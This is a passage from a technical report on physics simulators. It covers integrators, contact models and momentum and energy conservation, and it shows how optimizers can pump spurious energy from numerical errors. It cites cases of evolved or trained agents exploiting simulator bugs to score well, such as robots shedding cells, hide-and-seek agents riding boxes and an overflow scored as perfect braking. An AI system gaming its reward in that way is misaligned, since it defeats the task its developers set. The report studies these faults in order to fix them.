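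Howell and colleagues repeated the experiment to compare Dojo with MuJoCo. Their astronaut had no springs, damping, joint limits or contacts. It started at rest and moved its joints for one second under random controls, with time steps from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds. Dojo kept both linear and angular momentum constant to machine precision, but momentum drifted in MuJoCo in all scenarios.

The drift measured in MuJoCo could be well below what an optimizer could produce, because the test used small random controls, between 0 and 0.05. Random controls tend to push errors in varying directions, while an optimizer would search for a stroke whose errors add up, like the uneven arm sweeps above. Dojo's result does not have this weakness, because the cancellation holds for any controller.

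Howell and colleagues measured energy drift over 100 seconds, after the one second of actuation had ended. Dojo's energy oscillated within limits that narrowed as the time step got shorter. This shows that Dojo handles a passively tumbling body well, but because the motors were off, the test leaves open whether a controller could extract energy while it is acting. Testing that would require comparing the change in energy with the work done by the motors.

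### Current engines

The MuJoCo result is dated, since the program has changed a good deal since 2022. But MuJoCo still works in joint coordinates, and its developers defend their continuous-time approach partly on the grounds that it avoids the extra computation of variational integrators. Some drift that depends on the time step therefore seems likely to remain.

Nobody seems to have published the astronaut test for the current generation of engines. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark of physical accuracy, covers Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, but its momentum task is a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls in which striking the ball at one end makes the ball at the other end swing out. Isaac Sim and Newton had normalized transfer efficiencies of only 0.20 and 0.26, and Genesis produced no valid run. These scores are poor for contact, but they don't show that total momentum was lost, because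 balls that should have been motionless kept moving and may have carried the remaining momentum.

*Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* (2026) describes a closer match, an experiment with a simulator for robot hands that handle soft materials. With gravity, controls and the floor removed, a deformable block moving at 1.5 metres per second hit a free 2-kilogram box, either head-on or 3.5 centimetres off centre. Total linear and angular momentum stayed constant to about one part in a million at every grid spacing and time step tried. The box had to float freely because a robot holding it would have passed momentum to the ground through its fixed base. The result is good evidence that the collision code applies equal and opposite forces, and the check is easy enough to run that any simulator used for training could include it.

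*SDRS* (2024), which describes a simulator for optimizing the shapes of robots, proves that its contact and friction forces preserve linear momentum. For angular momentum, the proof covers only the component in the plane of contact, which the paper lists as a limitation. This leaves open whether a robot in the simulator could spin itself up by rubbing its limbs together.

### Outside forces and missing reactions

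Gravity is the mildest complication because it adds downward momentum at a known rate and does not change horizontal momentum. A jumping robot therefore cannot change the horizontal velocity of its center of mass in mid-air.

A floor with friction can supply momentum in any direction, as walking requires. The robot's total momentum is then no longer constant, but one can still check that it changes by exactly the impulse from the floor. This check would catch a robot that gains speed by slapping itself, but it would miss a fault in the contact model that gives the foot an unrealistically large push, because that push adds equally to the floor's impulse and to the robot's change in momentum.

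Momentum conservation is harder to apply in water, at least when the program represents the water only as a drag force. Sims's simulator did not compute the water's motion, so any momentum a creature gave the water left the simulation. Conserving momentum would not have stopped the twitching swimmers, because the simulator's rules allowed them to gain momentum by pushing against the drag.

A loose solver tolerance can also create false momentum. Dojo's published settings let its solver stop when the largest remaining error in the equations falls below 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, at 1,000 steps per second, each body could gain 0.01 kg·m/s of false momentum every second. The measured error was far smaller, probably because the equation for straight-line motion is linear in the unknowns, so a full step of Newton's method solves it down to rounding error. The error may be larger in a program that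 stops its solver early to save time. But if the program applies every trial impulse to both bodies at once, stopping early leaves errors in the joints without changing the total momentum.

Finally, no integrator can restore a reaction that the programmer left out. If the collision code applies the force f_k to the paddle but omits the −f_k on the trunk that the derivation above assumed, the creature will push itself along even under Störmer–Verlet. Variational integrators help somewhat, because a force derived from a potential that depends only on the distance between two bodies automatically comes with its reaction. For forces and impulses added by hand, the programmer must supply the reaction. Replacing Sims's integrator would therefore probably not have stopped his creatures from jumping by hitting themselves.

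The same fault can appear in rules that people don't usually think of as physics. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box, hold on to it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The game let players move with a box they were holding even when their feet were off the ground. A real person standing on a crate cannot drag it across the floor by its handles, because her feet push it back as hard as her hands pull it forward. A correction for overlapping bodies can have a similar effect without any force. If the program separates two overlapping parts by moving only one of them, the creature's centre of mass shifts slightly each time, even though its computed momentum is zero.

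## A spring with switchable stiffness: how a controller can pump energy from a symplectic integrator

Momentum conservation holds whatever a controller does, but a symplectic integrator's energy bound assumes that the forces follow one fixed rule, which a controller can change.

A mass on a spring is enough to show the problem if a controller can switch the spring's stiffness. Some robot joints contain adjustable springs, and a position controller that can change its own gain acts like an adjustable spring. The switching calculation below is original to this report.

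### A cycle that should gain nothing

Take a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness k (the w² of earlier sections), so that H = ½p² + ½kq². As long as k stays fixed, symplectic Euler keeps its modified energy exactly constant:

H − (hk/2) pq.

Over any stretch with fixed stiffness, H itself therefore changes by hk/2 times the change in pq.

Suppose the controller alternates between stiffnesses k₁ and k₂. Let pq equal A when it switches k₂ on, B when it switches k₂ off, and A again when the cycle closes. Then H changes by

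(hk₂/2)(B − A) while k₂ is on, and
(hk₁/2)(A − B) while k₁ is on.

Each switch also changes H, by half the change in stiffness times q². This is the work the controller does when it stiffens a stretched spring, or gets back when it softens one, so it isn't an error. The rest is the energy balance error of the cycle:

(h/2)(k₂ − k₁)(B − A).

For example, let k₁ = 4, k₂ = 1 and h = 0.01. The mass passes q = 1 moving outward with p = 1, and the controller softens the spring, which releases 1.5 units of energy. The mass reaches about q = 1.41 and returns to q = 1 with p = −1. The controller then stiffens the spring, which takes 1.5 units of work. The mass swings through the middle to the far side and returns to q = 1 with p = 1. A real mass would repeat this cycle forever, with an energy of 1 in the soft phase and 2.5 in the stiff phase. In the simulation, A is 1 and B is −1, so the mass gains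 about 0.03 units of spurious energy per cycle.

If every switch happens exactly at q = 1, each cycle raises the speed at that point by h(k₁ − k₂) = 0.03. After 100 cycles, the speed there has risen from 1 to 4 and the soft-phase energy from 1 to 8.5, although the controller has done no net work.

Swapping the two switches, so that the spring stiffens on the way out and softens on the way in, makes the mass lose energy instead. Random switching would add and remove energy about equally often, so a test with random controls can miss the energy pumping here, as in the astronaut test.

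### Half a step early

The gain comes from a timing error. In symplectic Euler, the force at each position represents the force from half a step before the mass gets there to half a step after. A new stiffness therefore affects the mass as if the controller had switched half a step early. At a speed of 1, the mass covers 0.005 in half a step, so it moves as though the spring had softened at 0.995 and stiffened at 1.005. A real controller that switched at those points would do 1.5 × (1.005² − 0.995²) = 0.03 units of work. In the simulation, both switches happen at q = 1, so the controller does no net work, but the mass still gains this energy.

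The exploit's effect is about as large as that of mistiming the controller by half a step, and real robots have delays of that size. But a real delay makes the switches late, which slows the mass, whereas the simulated error speeds it up.

In an actual run, the controller can switch stiffness only at whole steps, and the mass will rarely be exactly at q = 1 on one of them. The mass moves 0.01 per step, and if the two switching positions differ by that much, the true work changes by 0.03, as much as the error itself. The work calculation must therefore use the mass's actual position at each switch rather than q = 1.

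A controller that switches at the first step after the mass crosses q = 1 softens the spring at 1.005 and stiffens it at 0.995 on average, so it extracts 0.03 units of work per cycle. A real mass would slow down, but the simulated mass loses no energy on average because the integrator replaces what the controller takes. Monitoring only the energy of the mass would therefore not reveal the error.

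Friction can hide the effect. In the example above, a drag force of −cv removes more energy than the integrator adds once c exceeds about 0.004 per unit of time. Brüdigam and colleagues simulated a damped pendulum with a c of 1.5 per second. But the value of c needed to offset the added energy rises with stiffness. It is about 0.9 per second for a joint that vibrates 16 times a second in its stiff phase, with the same ratio between the two stiffnesses and a step of 0.001 seconds, so light damping would not stop the exploit there.

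### Störmer–Verlet needs three levels

When the controller switches between two Störmer–Verlet steps, the half-update before the switch uses the old stiffness and the half-update after it uses the new one, so the timing error disappears. For fixed k, the method keeps

H − (h²k²/8) q²

constant, so H changes by h²k²/8 times the change in q².

With two stiffness levels, the controller can't gain energy over a closed cycle without doing net work. If q² changes by D while k₂ is on, it must change by −D while k₁ is on, and the controller's net work is ½(k₁ − k₂)D. If this work is zero, D is zero, and so is the error. Otherwise, each unit of work changes H by 1 − h²(k₁ + k₂)/4 units, which is slightly less than 1. This ratio is the same in both directions, so the controller can't gain energy by putting it in and taking it out again.

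A third stiffness level makes a net energy gain possible, because different pairs of levels have different rates. The rate is 1 − 0.75h² for stiffnesses 1 and 2, and 1 − 1.25h² for 2 and 3. The controller can put work in at the first rate and take the same amount out at the second, so the mass loses less energy than it received.

One way to do this takes half an oscillation. The mass moves outward from q² = 2 to q² = 3 with k = 1. The controller sets k = 2 while the mass turns round and comes back to q² = 1, then k = 3 while it passes through the middle and out to q² = 2 on the other side. The changes in q² are 1, −2 and 1. If they are t, −2t and t, the controller's net work is

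−½(1·t − 2·2t + 3·t) = 0,

and the energy gain is

(h²/8)(1·t − 4·2t + 9·t) = h²t/4.

With t = 1 and h = 0.01, the mass gains 0.000025 per cycle, about 1,200 times less than under symplectic Euler. At h = 0.1 it gains 0.0025. A controller that can vary the stiffness smoothly has as many stiffness levels as it needs, so Störmer–Verlet reduces the energy it can gain from this exploit but does not eliminate it.

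### Closing the account at every step

An energy-conserving integrator does prevent the controller from gaining energy from integration error. While the stiffness is fixed, H stays constant up to solver tolerance and rounding. H changes only at the switches, by exactly the work the controller does there. The total change in energy therefore equals the total work, regardless of the number of stiffness levels or the timing of the switches.

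| Integrator | Constant while k is fixed | Two levels, no net work | Three levels, no net work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symplectic Euler | H − (hk/2)pq | can gain energy of order h | can gain energy of order h |
| Störmer–Verlet | H − (h²k²/8)q² | no gain | can gain energy of order h² |
| Implicit midpoint, linear spring | H | no gain | no gain |
| Discrete gradient, any spring | H | no gain | no gain |

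The implicit midpoint rule balances energy exactly only for linear springs. Celledoni and Høiseth (2017) treat the general case in *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*. A port-Hamiltonian system is a mechanical or electrical system described by its stored energy and the ports through which energy enters and leaves. It is passive if it can store or consume energy but not produce any, so a simulation that stays passive can't create energy from nothing.

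Celledoni and Høiseth prove that the exact energy balance of discrete-gradient methods, shown earlier for a motor force, extends to port-Hamiltonian systems under any control input. One of their methods averages the slope of the energy function along the straight line between the old and new states. They also prove that no Runge–Kutta method has this property for every energy function. Their counterexample is a system whose position advances at a constant rate, so the change in momentum depends on the integral of a force over position. A Runge–Kutta method samples that force at a fixed set of points, which cannot give the exact integral for every force.

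They then simulated a pendulum that starts with enough energy to go over the top, while a weak controller slowly drains that energy. The time step was long, at 0.5 units compared with about 6.3 for one small swing. The discrete-gradient method was hard to distinguish from the exact solution. The implicit midpoint rule and Heun's method both gave the wrong number of full turns before the pendulum settled. They tested only one starting state, chosen near a threshold, but in that case a small energy error changed the outcome of a controlled motion.

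Later work extends the result. *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations* (2025) proves an energy balance for systems that combine equations of motion with constraints, such as robots with rigid joints, but notes that finding a suitable discrete gradient is not trivial. *Energy-Consistent Splitting and Decomposition Approaches for Coupled port-Hamiltonian ODEs* (2026) divides the energy change in each step into a dissipated part and a supplied part. Their sum is exact, but each part is only second-order accurate, so a simulated motor may do slightly more or less work than a real one would.

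Many papers use a weaker standard. *Discrete-time port-Hamiltonian systems* (2018) distinguishes an exact energy balance from one that is only as accurate as the integrator, and finds that the exact balance needs extra conditions, such as a quadratic energy function with the implicit midpoint rule. *Preserving Lagrangian structure in data-driven reduced-order modeling of large-scale dynamical systems* (2022) repeats a common view, that variational integrators track changes in energy accurately under outside forces. The switching spring is consistent with that view, since an error of 0.03 on an energy of 2.5 is fairly small for one cycle, but a controller can repeat the cycle and accumulate the error.

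### Counting the motor's work

An exact balance also depends on measuring the work correctly. Suppose a simulator uses symplectic Euler and computes a motor's energy use as force times the velocity at the start of each step. A controller pushes a mass of 1 with force f for one step and with −f for the next. The mass ends at its original speed p, but the meter reads

f h p − f h (p + hf) = −h²f².

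If the meter counts braking as recovered energy, the motor appears to generate energy. With a 1-kilogram mass, a force of 100 newtons and a step of 0.01 seconds, this false gain is 1 joule for each pair of steps, or 50 joules per second. A score that penalizes energy use would then reward shaking. Using the average of the old and new velocities gives the correct reading, which is zero. In the discrete-gradient rule given earlier, the displacement is already the step length times this average, so force times displacement gives the right work.

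### Solving for the step size

An integrator with a fixed time step can't be symplectic, preserve momentum and conserve energy all at once. Some variational integrators get around this by solving for the length of each step so that a discrete energy stays constant. *Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (Sharma, Patil and Woolsey, 2018) extended this approach to systems with external forces.

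They first simulated a frictionless particle in a double well (two valleys with a hump between them), with an initial step of 0.01. The discrete energy was off by about 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ for a fixed-step method. But the discrete energy differs from the true energy by much more than either figure, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The equations for the step size also become harder to solve accurately as the steps get shorter.

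The advantage disappeared when Sharma and colleagues added damping to an oscillator. The fixed-step method's energy error shrank faster than the adaptive method's, and the adaptive method's steps kept getting longer, which would eventually make the simulation unstable. The researchers explain that the quantity their method preserves includes a term for the work of the outside force, so it is no longer the total energy. With negative damping, which adds energy as a motor might, the steps kept getting shorter. A controller could therefore influence the step size by adding or removing energy, which gives an optimizer something new to exploit.

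### Resonance without an agent

Molecular dynamics offers independent evidence that switching forces can pump energy into a system simulated with a symplectic integrator. Multiple-time-step methods, which take the long steps for slow forces mentioned earlier, apply those forces as occasional kicks and let the molecule move under its fast forces alone between kicks. Each stage is symplectic, but the forces alternate on a schedule, as they do in the switching spring.

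Stern and Grinspun tested one such method, r-RESPA, on a mass attached to a slow spring of frequency 1 and a fast spring of frequency ω. The slow spring acted as a kick once every h = 0.1 units of time, and the method took 100 small steps between kicks. Nothing outside pushed the mass, so there was no physical resonance, but the energy error rose sharply whenever ωh/π was close to a whole number. At those frequencies the mass completes a whole number of half-oscillations between kicks, so every kick comes at the same point of its swing or at the mirror image of that point.

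At the centre of a spike, each kick multiplies the amplitude by about 1 + h/(2ω). For the first spike, that is 0.16 percent growth per kick, which compounds to a factor of about 8 million over the 10,000 kicks in their run. The spike is only about 0.001 wide in ωh/π, so a programmer who picks ω at random would probably miss it, but an optimizer that can tune the stiffness could climb to it.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Some New Symplectic Multiple Timestepping Methods for Multiscale Molecular Dynamics Models* (2015) found the same instability in its improved methods when the long step came near a multiple of half the fast period. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) reports that resonance usually still limits the long step, and exceeding the limit can cause abnormal swings in kinetic energy.

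Adding friction and random forces can suppress the resonance. *Stochastic resonance-free multiple time-step algorithm for molecular dynamics* (2013) used long steps of up to 99 femtoseconds and compared the spacing of atoms with a benchmark that used steps of 0.5 femtoseconds. This approach suits chemists who want averages over many molecules, but it would help less with a robot, where the individual path matters.

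### Has an agent ever found such a cycle?

There appears to be no published case of an agent finding a switching cycle like the ones above. The swimmers that Sims evolved gained energy from explicit Euler's errors, which requires no switching. The hide-and-seek agents in *AI Finds A Way* exploited contact and actuation faults, for example by pushing a ramp through a wall to keep it from the other team.

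The lack of cases is only weak evidence that agents don't find these cycles. Many training tasks have enough damping to hide a small energy gain, and a robot that walks slightly too well because of such a cycle would not look strange. Few researchers seem to measure the energy balance during training. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes close. It uses neural networks that learn a system's dynamics from data, and an agent then practices in the learned model. It compares the change in energy along predicted motions with the work done by the actuators, and finds a much smaller mismatch when the network has the structure of Lagrangian mechanics built in. But it averages the absolute mismatch over many motions, which hides whether energy is gained or lost and can hide the one motion that an optimizer would repeat.

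Researchers could test this directly with little compute by giving an agent control of the stiffness in a frictionless simulation and rewarding it for the energy balance error. The agent should quickly find the two-level cycle under symplectic Euler, but nothing beyond solver and rounding error under a discrete-gradient method.

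## Robots that gained energy from collisions: faults in contact models

Unlike the switchable spring in the last section, a walking robot strikes the floor at every stride, so its simulator also needs a contact model, which sets the forces between touching bodies, including friction and bounce. Optimizers have exploited faults in these models too, and a better integrator removes only some of those faults. The low Newton's cradle scores in *GAUGE* suggest that current engines still handle collisions unevenly.

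### Robots that shed cells to get a longer time step

Nick Cheney and colleagues extended Sims's work by evolving soft robots made of cells. To save computation, their simulator set the time step by the number of cells, giving shorter steps to robots with more cells because it treated them as less stable. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator moved them in long steps. The robots' lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. When it detected one, it pushed the cells back out with an upward force. The push gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

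Three parts of the program together produced this exploit. The step-size rule let the body's design determine h. The collision check missed the moment of impact, so a cell could already be deep in the ground when the program first responded. The repair force then pushed the cell out as if it had compressed the ground and slowed down on the way in, although it had met no resistance.

Cheney's team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce how far robots sank into the ground. The extra damping absorbs energy from the force that pushes a robot back out, and the other two changes keep the time step short. The simulator still doesn't locate the moment of impact, so a weaker form of the error probably remained.

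### What one bounce can gain

A symplectic integrator with a fixed step would not have prevented this. The long-term energy bound requires smooth forces, and the force from a floor is not smooth. Even if the floor is modeled as a spring, the force is zero above the surface and abruptly starts to grow below it.

Suppose the floor pushes a mass of 1 upward with a force of k times its depth. Gravity matters little during such a short contact, so leave it out. While the mass is below the surface, symplectic Euler keeps H − (hk/2)pq constant, as it did for the switchable spring. Since q − hp is the previous position, this constant can also be written as

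½p² + ½k q_n q_{n−1}.

Let the mass go from height a to depth b on the step that enters the floor, and from depth c to height d on the step that leaves it. Setting the constant equal at both ends gives the energy gained in the bounce:

½k (cd − ab).

Störmer–Verlet produces the same positions, so it gives the same result. The gain is largest when the mass is exactly at the surface before it enters (a = 0) and the exit step is half below the surface and half above.

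For example, a simulation might have a 1-kilogram foot, a step of 0.01 seconds and a floor stiffness of 13,800 newtons per metre, so that the foot would sink only 0.7 millimetres at rest. If the foot arrives at 1 metre per second and is exactly at the surface at the end of a step, it is 10 millimetres deep after the next step, 6.2 millimetres deep after the second and 6.2 millimetres above the floor after the third. It leaves at 1.24 metres per second, with 53 percent more energy than it had on arrival. If the foot instead moves from 5 millimetres above the surface to 5 millimetres below it in one step, it leaves at 0.81 metres per second and has lost 34 percent of its energy.

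Over many landings at random heights, the gains and losses mostly cancel, but an optimizer can gain energy on every landing by adjusting the height of the foot by a few millimetres. Cutting the step to 0.001 seconds reduces the largest possible gain to about 0.35 percent per bounce. Lengthening it to 0.017 seconds reaches the stability limit, wh = 2, where the foot can leave the floor with three times its landing speed and nine times its landing energy. Cheney's robots probably benefited from a similar effect, although Lehman and colleagues do not give the equations for the ground force.

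### Finding the moment of impact

Variational collision integrators prevent a body from sinking into the floor without resistance by ending a time step at the moment of contact. Tran and Leok (2023), in *Lie Group Variational Collision Integrators for a Class of Hybrid Systems*, built one for a rigid body that bounces on a plane without losing energy. If a trial step ends with the body below the plane, the program discards the step and searches for a shorter one that ends at contact. It then changes the body's momentum using a jump rule, derived from the same discrete action principle as the rest of the method, and simulates the rest of the original time step.

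Tran and Leok ran two simulations of 100,000 steps each. In one, a cube hit the plane about 652 times. In the other, a body made of two joined ellipsoids hit it about 806 times. The energy stayed close to its starting value but drifted slightly with the collisions. It drifted because the steps are shortened around an impact, which breaks the fixed-step condition, and the shortened steps conserve a slightly different modified energy.

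The drift went mostly in one direction. Tran and Leok suspect the cause is their search for the impact time, which always stops with the body slightly above the plane. With an optimizer, a bias like this is worse than a random error of the same size because it accumulates with every collision. The effect was small here, but the tests had no motors or friction, which Tran and Leok leave to future work along with jointed bodies.

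When a sharp corner hits a flat floor, the mathematics allows a range of outcomes, whereas the direction in which the floor pushes a smooth body is clear. Tran and Leok therefore round the cube's corners very slightly so that each impact has only one outcome.

Sims's jumping creatures also exploited a bug involving corners, which threw a creature into the air when it struck two of its own corners together. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the underlying error. A program could produce such a result by measuring the speed of approach in one direction and applying the push in another. Suppose a part hits a fixed obstacle head-on at speed 1, and the program is meant to reverse that speed but pushes at 60 degrees to the line of approach. Reversing the speed along that line then takes twice the correct impulse, and the part leaves with 13 times its original energy.

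A shorter time step would not help with an error like this, because the program computes the rebound in a single calculation that does not involve h. The same is true of two other exploits in Lehman and colleagues' collection. In the video game *NERO*, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. In a simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, a program evolved to brake the planes applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and came out as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking.

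### An impact law that creates energy

An impact can also create energy in a program without bugs if the physical rules are inconsistent. Many simulators treat a collision as instantaneous and combine two rules. Under Newton's restitution rule, a contact point leaves the surface at a fixed fraction e of its approach speed. Under Coulomb's law, the sideways impulse from friction is at most μ times the upward impulse. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but friction tilts the total impulse away from the direction in which Newton's rule measures the rebound, much as in the corner example.

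The best-known case is the engineer Thomas Kane's double pendulum striking a rough surface. *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part I* (Glocker, 2012) analyses it in full. A simpler version with point masses also gains energy on impact. Two massless 1-metre rods, joined end to end, hang from a fixed pivot, with a 1-kilogram mass at the lower end of each. Both rods lean to the right, the upper one by 15 degrees from the vertical and the lower one by 45. The lower mass hits the floor moving down at 1 metre per second and left at 0.67. The coefficient of restitution e is 0.8, and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.4, which is just enough to stop the mass from sliding.

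After the impact, the lower mass must therefore move straight up at 0.8 metres per second. The rods then determine the speed of the upper mass, which rises from 0.47 to 1.13 metres per second.

| | Before impact | After impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy of lower mass | 0.72 J | 0.32 J |
| Energy of upper mass | 0.11 J | 0.64 J |
| Total | 0.83 J | 0.96 J |

The pendulum's energy has increased by 15 percent, although the floor never moved and so could not have done any work. The error is visible in the impulses. The floor exerts an impulse of 4.07 newton-seconds upward and 1.6 to the left, so friction pushes the mass in the direction it was already sliding. The upward push on the leaning rod drives its lower end to the right, and the rule requires enough friction to cancel that motion. In a real collision, the floor could return no more energy than it had absorbed while being compressed,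 but Newton's rule sets the rebound speed whether or not enough energy is available to produce it.

No integrator can correct this, because the calculation contains no time step. The fault matters for robots because a leg with a hip and a knee is a double pendulum. An optimizer maximizing running speed could search for landings whose posture and sideways motion add a little energy each time.

Glocker traces the energy gain to the combination of different restitution coefficients. In the example, the restitution coefficient is 0.8 for the vertical motion and zero for friction, since the sideways motion stops. If both were 0.8, the impact would exactly reverse the motion at 80 percent of its speed and leave 64 percent of the energy. He proves that an impact cannot add energy if the coefficients are equal or are small enough for the particular mechanism. Collisions without friction also cannot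 add energy if e is between 0 and 1.

The safe limit depends on posture. For the pendulum above, a landing in which the mass sticks cannot create energy if e is below about 0.75. If the upper rod leans by 35 degrees, so that the leg is nearly straight, the limit falls to about 0.33. A coefficient chosen for a pair of materials, such as rubber on concrete, could therefore be safe in one posture and create energy in another. Aghili (2021), in *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems*, derives such limits for jointed mechanisms in general, restricting the restitution coefficient when the contact sticks and the friction coefficient when it slips.

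Another remedy is to define restitution by energy. The energetic coefficient compares the energy a contact returns during expansion with the energy it absorbed during compression. *The Bounds on the Coefficients of Restitution* derives the limits on the coefficients for a rigid pendulum striking a fixed surface with friction. Newton's coefficient must stay below a limit smaller than 1, but the energetic coefficient can take any value from 0 to 1.

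A simulator can also model contact as a stiff spring with a damper instead of an instantaneous collision. The spring returns only the energy it has stored, and friction opposes the sliding at every instant, so the exact solution cannot gain energy. But the simulator then has to integrate a very brief motion with large forces, which brings back the integration errors of the bouncing foot. Rigid impact laws avoid these errors but have to be made consistent with energy conservation.

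### Sliding bodies that float

Some contact faults don't create energy. In many robot simulators, a sliding object hovers slightly above the floor, an error known as gliding or hydroplaning. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) attributes this error to the way these simulators make contact easy to compute. At each step, they find the new velocities by minimizing a convex function, which has no false minima where a solver could get stuck.

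The drawback is that the contact forces, as slopes of the function, must satisfy a symmetry condition. The effect of upward speed on friction must equal the effect of sliding speed on the upward force. Under Coulomb's law, friction is μ times the upward force N, and N falls as a body moves away from the floor. Upward speed therefore weakens friction, so by symmetry sliding has to strengthen N. In effect, the simulator treats a body sliding at speed s as if it were also approaching the floor at speed μs, and pushes it up.

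For a springy floor whose damping acts over a time τ, the body rises by approximately

(h + τ) μ s.

With μ = 0.5, a sliding speed of 1 metre per second and a step h of 0.01 seconds, the part that depends on h is 5 millimetres, and it shrinks towards zero as the step gets shorter. If τ is 0.02 seconds, the damping adds 10 millimetres, however short the step is. Kurtz and Castro report this lasting error in MuJoCo and in SAP, a contact solver in the robot simulator Drake. They also cite work that found gliding unacceptable for simulating four-legged robots.

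An energy check would not detect this fault, because once the body has reached a steady height, the floor does no vertical work and friction removes energy at the normal rate. A robot could still exploit the fault by learning to sweep its foot quickly over a carpet edge that would trip it in reality.

To fix this, Kurtz and Castro compute friction from the upward force at the start of the step. Friction then no longer depends on the new upward speed, so the symmetry condition doesn't require the upward force to depend on sliding. The problem stays convex, and the remaining error disappears as the step shrinks.

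### Three ways to compute contact

MuJoCo, Dojo and CENIC each make a different compromise. MuJoCo uses soft contact, which lets bodies overlap a little, and a convex formulation with a unique solution at every step. Its speed, which Kurtz and Castro call remarkable, has made it popular for reinforcement learning, but they criticize its non-physical parameters. Howell and colleagues add that its contact forces can act before bodies touch, and that objects that should be at rest can creep.

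Dojo combines its variational integrator with hard contact. The distance between two bodies can't be negative, the contact force can't pull them together, and the product of distance and force must be zero, so a force acts only when the bodies touch. Dojo builds on *Linear-Time Contact and Friction Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates using Variational Integrators* (Brüdigam, Janeva and colleagues, 2021), which included contact and friction in a variational integrator with computing time proportional to the number of bodies and contact points. That paper approximated the range of possible friction forces by a pyramid, whereas Dojo uses the exact round cone. In Howell and colleagues' test, a sliding box drifted sideways with the pyramid and went straight with the cone.

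They also dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a flat floor. In Dojo, its feet stayed above the floor by less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre with every time step they tried. In MuJoCo, the feet sank 28 millimetres into the floor with a step of 0.01 seconds and 46 millimetres with a step of 0.001, and the simulation failed with a step of 0.1. Since the shorter step gave the deeper penetration, the main cause can't be integration error and is probably the softness of the contact model. A floor that gives way by several centimetres cushions a landing, so a controller trained on it might land harder than a real robot could tolerate.

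Dojo's accuracy takes more computation. Howell and colleagues expect it to remain slower than MuJoCo, which they say also has more features and is more reliable. Because the contact equations are not convex, the solver is not guaranteed to find a solution, although they say this has not been a problem in practice. Dojo also treats collisions as inelastic (e = 0), which prevents the false energy gain in Kane's pendulum but means that objects cannot bounce. Dojo's energy stayed within bounds in the astronaut test, but that test involved no contact, so it does not show how well the energy balance holds during impacts.

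CENIC models contacts as springy and uses error-controlled integration, as did the method that replaced Euler's in Sims's simulator. CENIC computes each interval twice, once as a single step and once as two half steps. If the resulting positions differ by more than a set tolerance, it tries again with a shorter step. The step length therefore depends on the motion, and a robot can't increase it merely by having fewer cells.

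Error control used to be too slow for simulating robots, because stiff contacts forced it to take tiny steps. CENIC makes error control much faster by using a convex solver that converges at any step size. Kurtz and Castro tested it on a recording of a real robot that dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tipped them onto a wire dish rack. With fixed steps, the simulation needed a step of 0.001 seconds to stop objects from rattling or passing through one another, and ran at about a fifth of real-time speed. With error control, it had no visible faults and ran at more than three times real-time speed.

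| | MuJoCo | Dojo | CENIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | soft | hard, no bounce | stiff springs and dampers |
| Time step | fixed | fixed | set by error tolerance |
| Penetration, Atlas drop | 28 to 46 mm | none | not tested |
| Penetration, Spot drop, 0.001 s step | up to 31 mm | not tested | 6.4 mm |
| Solver guaranteed to converge | convex problem, unique solution | no | yes |
| Gliding as the step shrinks | remains | not a convex model | disappears |

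The Spot figures come from Kurtz and Castro, who dropped a model of the four-legged robot in both simulators. They used MuJoCo's default settings and switched off CENIC's error control for this comparison. The simulators use different contact stiffnesses, so the result partly reflects those choices.

CENIC does not conserve energy through contact. Kurtz and Castro simulated a ball that should have bounced forever and measured how much energy it had lost after ten seconds and 11 bounces. The loss shrank in proportion to the step size. With a second-order version, it shrank as the square of the step size, but that version was 5 to 20 times slower in a test with 20 objects falling into a bin. They chose the first-order version, partly because robot simulation rarely requires strict energy conservation. Strict conservation may be needed when an optimizer can exploit energy errors, although a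 method that loses energy gives it less to exploit than one that gains energy.

The error test also checks only positions, because velocities change so abruptly at an impact that including them would make the simulation more than ten times slower in scenes with many contacts. But if the tolerance corresponds to 1 millimetre and the step is 0.01 seconds, two estimates of a rebound speed can differ by 0.1 metres per second and still pass. For a foot landing at 1 metre per second, that makes the rebound energy uncertain by about 20 percent. A tighter tolerance would reduce this uncertainty, as would a separate check that no passive contact returns more energy than it received.

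## A rocket landing planned with fourteen integrators

CENIC shortens a time step when its error estimate is too large. A trajectory planner usually can't do this, because it fixes its time points before the search begins. *MPC for nonlinear systems* (2026), a review of planning methods for control, notes that adapting the steps to the error requires a new grid in one common type of planner, and that this changes the size of the problem. Many planners therefore keep a fixed grid, and a coarse one if they have to run quickly on board a vehicle.

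### Equations at a few time points

A planner works out a whole motion at once. Its unknowns are the states x_1, x_2, … at a series of time points, called nodes, and the controls u_1, u_2, … that act between them. The integrator provides a rule Ψ for computing the state one step later, and the planner requires

x_{k+1} = Ψ(x_k, u_k)

for every step. It adds limits, such as a maximum thrust, and fixes where the motion starts and ends. A general-purpose solver then adjusts all the unknowns together until every equation holds and no small change improves the score. Engineers call this multiple shooting. Direct collocation, a close relative, describes the motion with polynomials and makes them satisfy the equations of motion at chosen points.

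Either way, the solver checks the motion only against the discrete equations. Suppose a planner has to raise the energy of a mass on a frictionless spring 20-fold with as little force as possible, using 15 nodes and a step with wh = 0.5. Under explicit Euler, the energy grows by 25 percent per step even without force, reaching almost 23 times the original after 14 steps, so the best plan is to apply none. Every equation holds exactly and the solver reports success, but a real mass would keep oscillating with its original energy.

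Engineers usually catch such a plan by replaying its controls in an accurate simulation with very short time steps and checking where the motion ends up.

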